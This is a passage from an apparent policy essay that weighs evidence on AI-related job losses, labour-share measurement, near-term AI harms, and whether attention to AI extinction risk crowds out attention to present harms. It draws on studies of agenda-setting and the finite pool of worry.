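A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, the relative fall was only about 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that the discrepancy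 is concentrated in education, healthcare and public administration, and comes partly from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

### Why other studies find so little

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale examine whether the mix of occupations across the whole US economy has shifted since ChatGPT's release. Over the first 33 months, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The researchers concede that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

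For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 2%.

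Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026, when they thought workplace AI might finally be common enough to affect new graduates. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one made the recent graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

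These results differ partly because each team counted different things. A graduate who hoped to write software but takes a job in a shop is not counted as working in an exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. The large gap found by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the absence of a rise in unemployment found by Fairlie and Wu could therefore both be correct. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, so moves into other jobs have absorbed most of the loss. The Danish comparison of chatbot users with other workers covers people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss applicants whom nobody hired.

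The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records end in 2024 and the Yale analysis in the summer of 2025, while the gap in the ADP data was still widening in June 2026. Household surveys include so few young people in any one occupation that they could miss a moderate decline. Together, the studies rule out large losses across the economy up to the dates they cover. Entry-level hiring has probably fallen in some exposed occupations, but the national decline could be well below 19%, and AI's part in it is unknown.

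### The US labour market in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and 4.0% in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But hiring was weak. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), in *Fortune*, reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Layoffs were also low. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reports that employers laid off 1.6 million workers in September, about 1% of payrolls, and that in early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. This combination of weak hiring and few layoffs makes it hard to find a first job, even though people who already have jobs are comfortable.

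Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may account for part of the gap. Nobody knows whether white-collar jobs would have kept growing at the earlier rate without AI.

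Companies' own explanations give a much smaller number. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the 1.6 million layoffs in a typical recent month. Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, vary widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. In November, they attributed about 21,000 of 75,321 announced cuts (28%) to AI, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

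These figures record the reason a company gave when it announced cuts. They leave out hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrank as people left, which seem to account for most of the change in the Stanford data. They may also include cuts that AI did not cause, because an executive may prefer to cite automation to investors rather than falling sales. In other cases a company dismisses people to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do their work. Some of November's announcements came from insurers and makers of consumer products describing long-term plans, so the jobs may not disappear for years. The drop between May and October and the rebound in November must reflect the timing of a few large announcements and changes in what companies choose to say, because AI's abilities did not fall and recover over those months.

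Goldman's economists directly estimated the net effect at about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026. Over a year, that would be less than 0.1% of US payrolls. They also found that datacentre-linked construction employment was 319,000 above its trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished and seldom go to the people who lost office jobs.

There is little sign so far of an AI productivity boom. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is an ordinary rate of growth. Lichtenberg concludes that AI looks more like a boom in capital spending than a revolution in productivity.

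Estimates of the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, depend on what they count. The US national accounts put employees' pay and benefits at slightly less than half of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Kulveit and colleagues gave labour's share as about 60%, and AI Frontiers puts it at about two-thirds. The gap between these figures is not evidence of a sudden fall in the labour share, because the national accounts figure counts only employees and divides their pay by all the income in the economy. Higher estimates usually add the part of self-employed people's earnings that pays for their work, and many cover only the business sector, which leaves out income such as the rental value of people's own homes.

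Labour's share of income depends on how it is measured. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which employees receive 50, the self-employed earn 8 for their work, and 10 is the rental value of housing. Employees' share is 50%. Adding the self-employed raises labour's share to 58%, and also leaving housing out of the total raises it to 64% (58 ÷ 90), although workers earn the same amount in each case. The figure below half is a low for its series, but that series has drifted down since about 1970, so AI cannot explain most of the decline.

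### Three forecasts and a case for acting early

Forecasts differ more than the data. Tawil sorts them into three camps.

The *alarmed* expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work over roughly the next decade. Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The alarmed expect employers to adopt AI quickly because it is cheap and works around the clock, and they share Amodei's doubt that new jobs will replace the lost ones.

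The *patient* camp expects the same changes to take several decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and compare it to electricity. Manufacturers took more than forty years to redesign their factories for electric power. If a system is right 99% of the time and nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone may still have to check everything. Firms also have to reorganise their data and settle who is liable for mistakes.

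The *excited* expect AI to create more work than it removes. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, think markets will make this happen on their own. Others, including Autor and Brynjolfsson, think it is possible if employers and governments use AI to extend what workers can do.

Tawil reduces the dispute to how fast AI will improve and spread, and how strongly and quickly new work will appear. Evidence on the first question was mixed when he wrote. In March 2026, expert judges rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than professionals on 83% of a set of work tasks, but the best system tested on longer freelance projects completed only about 4% to a human standard. Models have improved quickly since then, which weakens the patient camp's argument about capability more than its argument that organisations are slow to adopt AI. Low unemployment in 2026 is what the patient camp expected,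 but it is weak evidence against the alarmed camp, whose forecast depends on more capable systems and has not yet reached its deadline.

According to Goldman's economists, past recessions suggest that job losses from AI might come late and then all at once. Routine jobs, such as clerical and machine work, disappeared in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return. The bank expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year before AI displaces more workers, and estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition.

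Tawil argues that governments should start preparing before they know which camp is right. Even many in the patient camp expect occupations such as customer service to shrink substantially within fifteen years, so some workers will need help whichever camp is right. He recommends collecting better data on how firms use AI and running trials of short training courses and of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers whose new jobs pay less than their old ones. The benefits of one major US retraining programme faded over time, partly because some of the skills it taught became obsolete, which is a reason to run trials before a recession forces governments to spend in a hurry.

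This is a persuasive case for measures that would have few drawbacks if the disruption turns out to be slow. It does not support measures with serious drawbacks, such as restricting the use of AI to protect jobs, because whether those are worthwhile depends on which forecast is correct.

### Cyberattacks, discrimination and fraud

Other near-term harms are harder to add up, and the best figures usually describe single cases. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. AI-aided attacks have become more common since.

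*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients it selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

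Fraud can be very costly to a single victim. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after joining a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

### Who loses, and for how long

So far, young people have lost out mainly in entry-level hiring. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Women are more exposed to AI than men because of the occupations they work in. In the Stanford sample, 65% of women worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about 50% of men.

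Older workers suffer more after losing a job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei tracked people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The extra delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over, and three weeks for younger people. These workers came from exposed occupations, but AI did not necessarily cause each job loss.

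Mei found effects of similar size in earlier waves of technological change, using records that go back to 1979. In those waves, displaced workers' real earnings grew more slowly for years, and they remained more likely to lose another job. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. A person can therefore be worse off for a decade after a change from which national employment recovers in a year or two.

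Some near-term harms are much easier to reverse than others. A hospital can correct a biased program once somebody finds the bias, although patients who missed treatment may not recover what they lost. Victims of theft sometimes get their money back, but they can't make stolen data private again. Wage insurance can replace part of a lost income, but it does less for a 23-year-old who never gets a first job in their field, because it can't replace the experience they miss. If firms stop training beginners for long enough, they will also run short of experienced staff, and rebuilding that supply would take years.

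## Is policy attention really scarce?

Two serious problems need ranking only if work on one leaves less of some resource for the other. In the ranking argument, that resource is "policy attention", but the phrase covers at least six resources: public worry, media coverage, legislative time, expert staff, money and political capital, which is the goodwill and favours a leader uses up to win support for a difficult measure. How quickly the supply of each can grow also matters, because a one-year shortage is a weaker reason for ranking than a permanent one. The table gives a rough judgement on each resource.

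| Resource | Does one issue's use leave less for another? | How fast can the supply grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Public worry | Usually not much, because people can worry about several things at once | Within months or a few years |
| Media coverage | Yes for front pages and for readers' time, less so for the total amount published | Online space grows quickly, readers' time hardly at all |
| Legislative time | Yes for final debates and votes, much less in committees and agencies | Slowly at the top; governments can add committees and agencies over years |
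| Expert staff | Yes in the short run, especially for people with rare skills | Months to hire, years to train |
| Money | Yes within a fixed budget, less over several years | Usually a few per cent a year, with occasional large jumps |
| Political capital | Often, though a popular success can restore it | Unpredictably |

### A zero-sum model of the public agenda

Agenda-setting theory explains how some problems get the attention of the public and governments while others do not. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that the theory had always assumed a zero-sum contest, in which one issue can rise only if another falls, because news outlets and the public can handle only so many issues at once. A US network newscast ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. When people could name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more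 than four or five on average. New outlets such as CNN added to the volume of news, but Zhu doubted that they enabled people to follow more issues, and he considered the audience's limit the most fundamental one.

His model predicts the weekly change in public concern about an issue:

Δ*P*<sub>t</sub> = *b* Σ<sub>i</sub>(*M*<sub>t−1</sub> × *Q*<sub>i,t−1</sub>) − *c* Σ<sub>i</sub>(*N*<sub>i,t−1</sub> × *P*<sub>t−1</sub>).

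*P* is the percentage of people who call the issue the country's most important problem, and *M* is the number of news stories about it. *Q*<sub>i</sub> and *N*<sub>i</sub> are the same two quantities for each competing issue *i*. The first sum represents recruitment, in which coverage of the issue attracts people who had been more concerned about something else. The second represents defection, in which coverage of other issues draws people away. The constants *b* and *c* measure the strength of each effect.

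Suppose 20% of people name the budget deficit and 10% name a war, and last week brought 30 stories about the deficit and 10 about the war. If *b* and *c* were both 0.005, the deficit would gain 1.5 percentage points from the war (0.005 × 30 × 10) and lose 1 point to it (0.005 × 10 × 20), for a net gain of half a point.

Zhu tested the model on the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. He measured public concern using 16 national polls, and news coverage by counting stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news of three networks. The deficit and the war competed, with recruitment coefficients of 0.53 and 0.47. Deficit news drew public concern away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. The reverse happened after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allies built up their forces.

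News about the deficit or the war, however, increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters speculating about the damage to the economy. He called this one-way attraction because news about the recession had no statistically clear effect on concern about the other two issues.

Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships fitted his prediction, but two of those four were not statistically significant. That leaves two clear cases of competition and two clear cases of the opposite. He also had only 16 polls for 48 weeks, so he estimated most of the weekly values by drawing straight lines between polls, and the three issues accounted for only 40% of the answers. The polls asked people for the most important problem, so one issue could hardly gain without another losing, regardless of how much people cared about each.

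Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used the same kind of question over a much longer period, analysing Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020. They found that issues on the American public agenda mostly competed, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over that time. Issues involving materialist values, such as economic and physical security, were more likely to compete with each other, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as freedom and self-expression, were more likely to rise together. Job loss is a materialist concern, but rule by a small group threatens both security and freedom, so the finding is not a firm basis for predicting whether these two issues would compete.

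When pollsters ask about each problem separately, people report several strong worries at once. George Mason University's *Top public worries in the U.S* (2025) reports that in a May 2025 US survey, 54% of people were very worried about government corruption, 48% about the cost of living and 47% about the economy. These figures add up to 149%, so many people must have been very worried about at least two of the three. A question about the single most important problem would not have shown this overlap.

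### What COVID-19 did to concern about climate change

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so growing fear of one threat leaves less for others. The related finite pool of attention hypothesis extends this idea to what people notice, think about and discuss. Studies of the 2008 recession found that economic trouble displaced concern about climate change. The pandemic was a natural experiment because an enormous new threat appeared within weeks, for reasons unrelated to public opinion on the climate.

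Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", ratings fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for COVID-19, although the two were about level as threats to the United Kingdom.

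Public discussion changed much more. In about 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell 56%, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total in those six months. If people had added these to their usual tweets, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%, so they must also have tweeted less about the climate. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined all the links that Americans shared on Facebook and found that climate content fell 80% in spring 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

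Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, tested the two hypotheses side by side in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An early version from 2020, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about the climate too.

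In the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 among 5,059 Americans went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change and 0.17 more about the economy, but with no significant difference in worry about illegal immigration. This pattern weakens the explanation that some people worry more than others about everything, which would make any two worries appear related. People who were more worried about COVID-19 also supported climate policies more strongly in all three countries.

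Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, came to the opposite conclusion about worry after studying nearly 19 million tweets about climate change. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer climate tweets, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The yearly number of climate tweets fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and found that the effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened each year after that.

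The surveys are better evidence about worry than the tweets, which may have become calmer because people felt calmer or because the most frightened people were posting about the virus instead. Evensen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people the same questions both times. However, school strikes and wildfires may have raised concern about the climate between the two surveys and hidden a fall caused by the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

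Steady public worry is only limited comfort to campaigners, because politicians respond to the concerns people raise with them as well as to people's private fears. Climate change was again a background issue in the 2026 US election year, behind prices, conflict in the Middle East and AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). More than half of Americans still considered it a very or moderately big problem.

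Worry about climate change may also have been unusually hard to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would explain why the pandemic affected it less than the 2008 recession had. Worry about AI is newer. Knight (2026) reports in *Pew survey* that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. GZERO Media (2026) reports that in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Public worry can evidently grow fast, but recent worries may also be easier to displace.

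### The bottleneck in legislatures

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, observed that a person consciously attends to one thing at a time, whereas an organisation can divide into parts that work on many things in parallel. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) applies this to American government. Communities of specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups can consider thousands of issues simultaneously, but Congress as a whole and the president take up major issues only one or a few at a time.

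Governments can do routine work on two AI problems at the same time. A labour agency can investigate biased hiring software in the same week that a defence committee reviews the rules for autonomous weapons. But specialists left to themselves usually make small adjustments. Large changes generally require attention from senior policymakers, who may have to take up the two problems one at a time.

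In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Public and political attention then moved on, and specialists took over the subject again. Baumgartner and colleagues find that institutions created during such bursts of attention often outlast them. An issue may therefore need top-level attention only briefly, which would make the bottleneck less severe than it appears from a count of major laws.

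When an issue loses its place on the policy agenda, the result is usually a delay. This is tolerable for many problems, but if a country put off responding to gradual disempowerment, its citizens might lose bargaining power in the meantime. The top level of government also takes up issues in irregular bursts, so an issue that misses one may wait years for the next.

In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) examines whether the "serial shift", his term for the move from many issues to one at the decision stage, frees committees to attend to other matters. He measured disagreement in committees by the separate "views" that members attach to committee reports. When an issue caused more conflict at the decision stage, members also attached more views on it in committee. The effect was short-lived, and the evidence was strongest for the environment,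 international affairs, and science and technology. A fight in Congress over one AI problem might therefore draw committees towards the same problem for a while.

The capacity of government can grow over decades. In *The Politics of Information*, Baumgartner and Jones (2012) describe a "Great New-Issue Expansion" in post-war America. New agencies and committees can let government work on more issues at once, but they do not give a president more hours or Congress many more days for final votes. Legislators can save time by putting several measures into one bill. The 1968 crime act combined grants for local police with rules on wiretapping and handgun sales, and an AI bill could likewise cover both displaced workers and the government's own use of AI. But each addition gives somebody another reason to vote against the whole bill, so combining measures uses up some political capital.

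### Staff, money and political capital

Policymakers have far more information than they can use. Jones and Baumgartner's *The Politics of Attention* (2005) explains that interest groups, agencies and researchers all press their findings on government, and the hard part is choosing what to act on. Their paper *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) gives the example of Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Policymakers treated the plentiful information about problems there as irrelevant until the press published photographs of the abuse. Another report on AI and jobs, or on AI and dictatorship, achieves little if nobody in government has time to read it.

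Expert staff are scarce in a more ordinary way, since an office with ten AI specialists cannot run two projects that each need six, and training more may take years. LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* cites Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution's observation that issues differ in both the supply of capacity and the demand for it. Hiring more congressional staff in general would not necessarily bring in anyone who could examine an AI model. But some of what specialists learn is reusable. Someone who has learned to test hiring software already has part of the training needed to test a more powerful system.

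Public money grows more steadily. Jones and Baumgartner found that the typical US government programme had grown by about 4% a year since 1947, doubling roughly every 18 years. But most programmes change little in most years, while a few suddenly expand or shrink. Two new AI programmes would therefore compete for a small amount of uncommitted money in an ordinary year, but in a crisis a government may find enough for both, or cut one to pay for the other.

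Political capital is harder to measure. A president who calls in favours to pass a tax on AI companies to support displaced workers may have few left when asking the same legislators to restrict government surveillance. But a popular law can attract new supporters and make the next one easier to pass. Baumgartner and colleagues describe such bandwagon effects in periods of rapid change, when politicians who had ignored an issue rush to get involved. Competition for political capital is therefore likely to be worst when an issue has few supporters, as long-run dangers often do.

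### Two concerns about one technology

Climate change and COVID-19 have little to do with each other, whereas job loss and power concentration can result from the same AI systems. Related issues often gain attention together. Sisco and colleagues found that tweets and news stories about the economy and unemployment increased along with those about COVID-19, while climate change and terrorism lost attention. In Zhu's study, news about the war similarly increased attention to the recession.

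Environmental politics offers a closer parallel. *Ascendant Public Opinion*, a study of American attitudes, shows that climate change took up a growing share of environmental news and came to dominate how people thought about the environment. Its estimates imply that this made Americans more concerned about the environment and more divided over it by party. One prominent problem can thus raise concern about a whole field while other problems in that field lose coverage.

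Concerns about a single subject can also compete directly. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in April 2014, killing more than 300 people, the public blamed both the government, for a botched rescue, and the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun. *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park, 2017) tracked online news, blogs and Twitter for four months and found that attention to one displaced attention to the other. This happened in both conservative and liberal outlets, and on platforms with almost unlimited space.

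The cases probably differ because of how the topics were connected. Unemployment was a consequence of the pandemic, so discussing one led easily to the other. The government and the ferry's owner were rival candidates for blame. Job loss and the loss of political leverage are more like the pandemic and unemployment, because falling wages are one way people could lose influence. But campaigners can make them rivals by arguing over which is the real danger of AI, as the distraction argument encourages. The connection is also weaker for some long-run dangers than for others. News of layoffs might prompt people to ask who owns the machines, but it would hardly lead them to ask whether a comfortable distant future could have been much better.

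Even when concerns compete, one may lose less than another gains. In an experiment by the economist John Conlon, information about one attribute of a choice made people 69% more responsive to that attribute and 10% less responsive to the others. If there were seven others of equal weight, their combined losses would roughly cancel the gain, but each would lose little. People also seem able to hold both AI concerns at issue here. *What concerns people about AI* describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns separately. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.8 for the elimination of jobs and 2.74 for concentration of power. These averages do not show that the same people held both worries, and they are weaker evidence than experiments and policy records that directly test whether one AI concern displaces another.

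The dangers of AI success and near-term AI harms compete more for resources reserved for AI because they involve the same technology. The pandemic and climate change needed different scientists, but the few officials who can test an advanced AI model may be needed for work on both hiring discrimination and autonomous weapons. A newspaper's only AI reporter or a two-hour hearing on AI may also have to cover both. The argument for ranking them is therefore strongest for specialists' time, the final stage of legislation and a leader's political capital, over periods of perhaps a year or two. A minister with room for one major AI bill has to decide what goes into it. The argument is much weaker for public concern, and the evidence gives campaigners little reason to avoid discussing one danger for fear of reducing concern about another.

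## Has concern about long-run AI risk displaced attention to near-term harms?

The third premise of the ranking argument is that attention to one AI problem reduces attention to another. People who make the distraction argument think talk of extinction has already drawn the public, lawmakers and funders away from the harm AI is doing now. The complaint became common in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

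Experiments since then have found little sign that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. There is less evidence on legislation and funding, and it is harder to interpret. Almost all of this evidence concerns extinction and AI takeover, so it is much less informative about whether the dangers of success compete with near-term harms.

### The case that extinction talk distracts

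In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The same year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a widely discussed subject attracts more discussion. Rules written with a future superintelligence in mind may also suit present problems badly.

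Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which is possible but so unlikely that societies spend little to prevent it. They would let research on the subject continue but object to making the risk a global priority, because they think this would take attention and resources from AI's effects on workers, privacy and security.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the strongest version of the argument. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that work on present harms and research on long-term safety could inform each other, but they think this becomes impossible when people adopt a method that gives extinction overwhelming weight. Suppose a grant could either save 1,000 lives for certain or lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion. If a trillion people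 might live in the future, the two options save the same number of lives in expectation. If a quadrillion might, the second is worth a thousand times as much, and discovering that a present harm is worse than previously thought is unlikely to make up the difference. Loi and colleagues conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

Critics add that people concerned about long-run AI risk have money and access to policymakers. The foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. Critics also argue that warnings about superintelligence suit AI companies because they cost the companies nothing this year, whereas rules on discrimination or energy use might cost them money.

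This is a good account of how a committed longtermist (someone who gives the far future dominant weight) would rank the two problems, but it explains less well what has happened to attention. The money and the senator's time would not necessarily have gone to near-term harms otherwise. A foundation that cares most about the far future might have spent the $336 million on preventing pandemics instead.

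The critics differ on which problems are neglected, and several of the problems they name are dangers of AI success. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that debate about AI escaping control pushes aside questions about who owns data, who holds power and who receives the economic gains. Richards and colleagues include mass surveillance and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among the present concerns they consider neglected. Someone who worries mainly about power concentration could therefore accept the distraction argument in full and see their own concern as one of those neglected.

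### Four supposed effects of existential-risk talk

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
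- it helps AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about possible future AI.

The second premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether this discussion caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues attribute both the investment and the alarm about AI to ChatGPT, and think the extra money could pay for work on present and future problems alike. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries while playing down the risks, so executives evidently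 don't need to warn of extinction to be heard. AI executives' lobbying for self-regulation may well distract from current harms, but companies in many industries lobby that way.

The evidence that AI companies steer discussion towards the future is limited. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks, which looks more like an attempt to suppress discussion of harm in general. Frightening people about the future would also be a risky strategy for a company that wanted to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues accept, however, that a company could distract people by talking only about abstract future systems and belittling current harms.

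In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that thinking about a large risk can lead people to consider many smaller ones on the way to it. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about current harms, but it may do almost nothing to reduce existential risk.

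One of these researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. The objection about ChatGPT is nonetheless convincing, because one event can easily cause two trends. The argument about company interests is also less one-sided than critics suggest. In 2023, Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both complained that speculation about distant threats was distracting from immediate ones. But the reconstruction leaves out the simplest mechanism, which Richards and colleagues emphasise: long-run risks and near-term harms compete directly for a limited number of laws, grants and research hours. This competition could occur even if none of the four effects were real.

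### What would count as displacement

Near-term harms have lost attention to existential risk only if they receive less than they would have received without it. If *A*<sub>1</sub> is the attention they get and *A*<sub>0</sub> is what they would have got otherwise, the amount displaced is

*D* = *A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>.

Nobody can observe *A*<sub>0</sub> directly. Suppose newspapers published 100 stories about biased algorithms in one year and 150 in the next. If the arrival of ChatGPT alone would have raised the number to 180, talk of extinction displaced 30 stories even though coverage grew by half. A drop from 100 stories to 80 would not be evidence of displacement if editors had been losing interest anyway. Trends in coverage, laws or grants can mislead in either direction. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because its control group provides an estimate of *A*<sub>0</sub>.

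In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Through the online platform Prolific, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies.

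Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about immediate dangers, and a third only about benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third study, participants answered all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading about existential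 threats.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability of causing existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of causing existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
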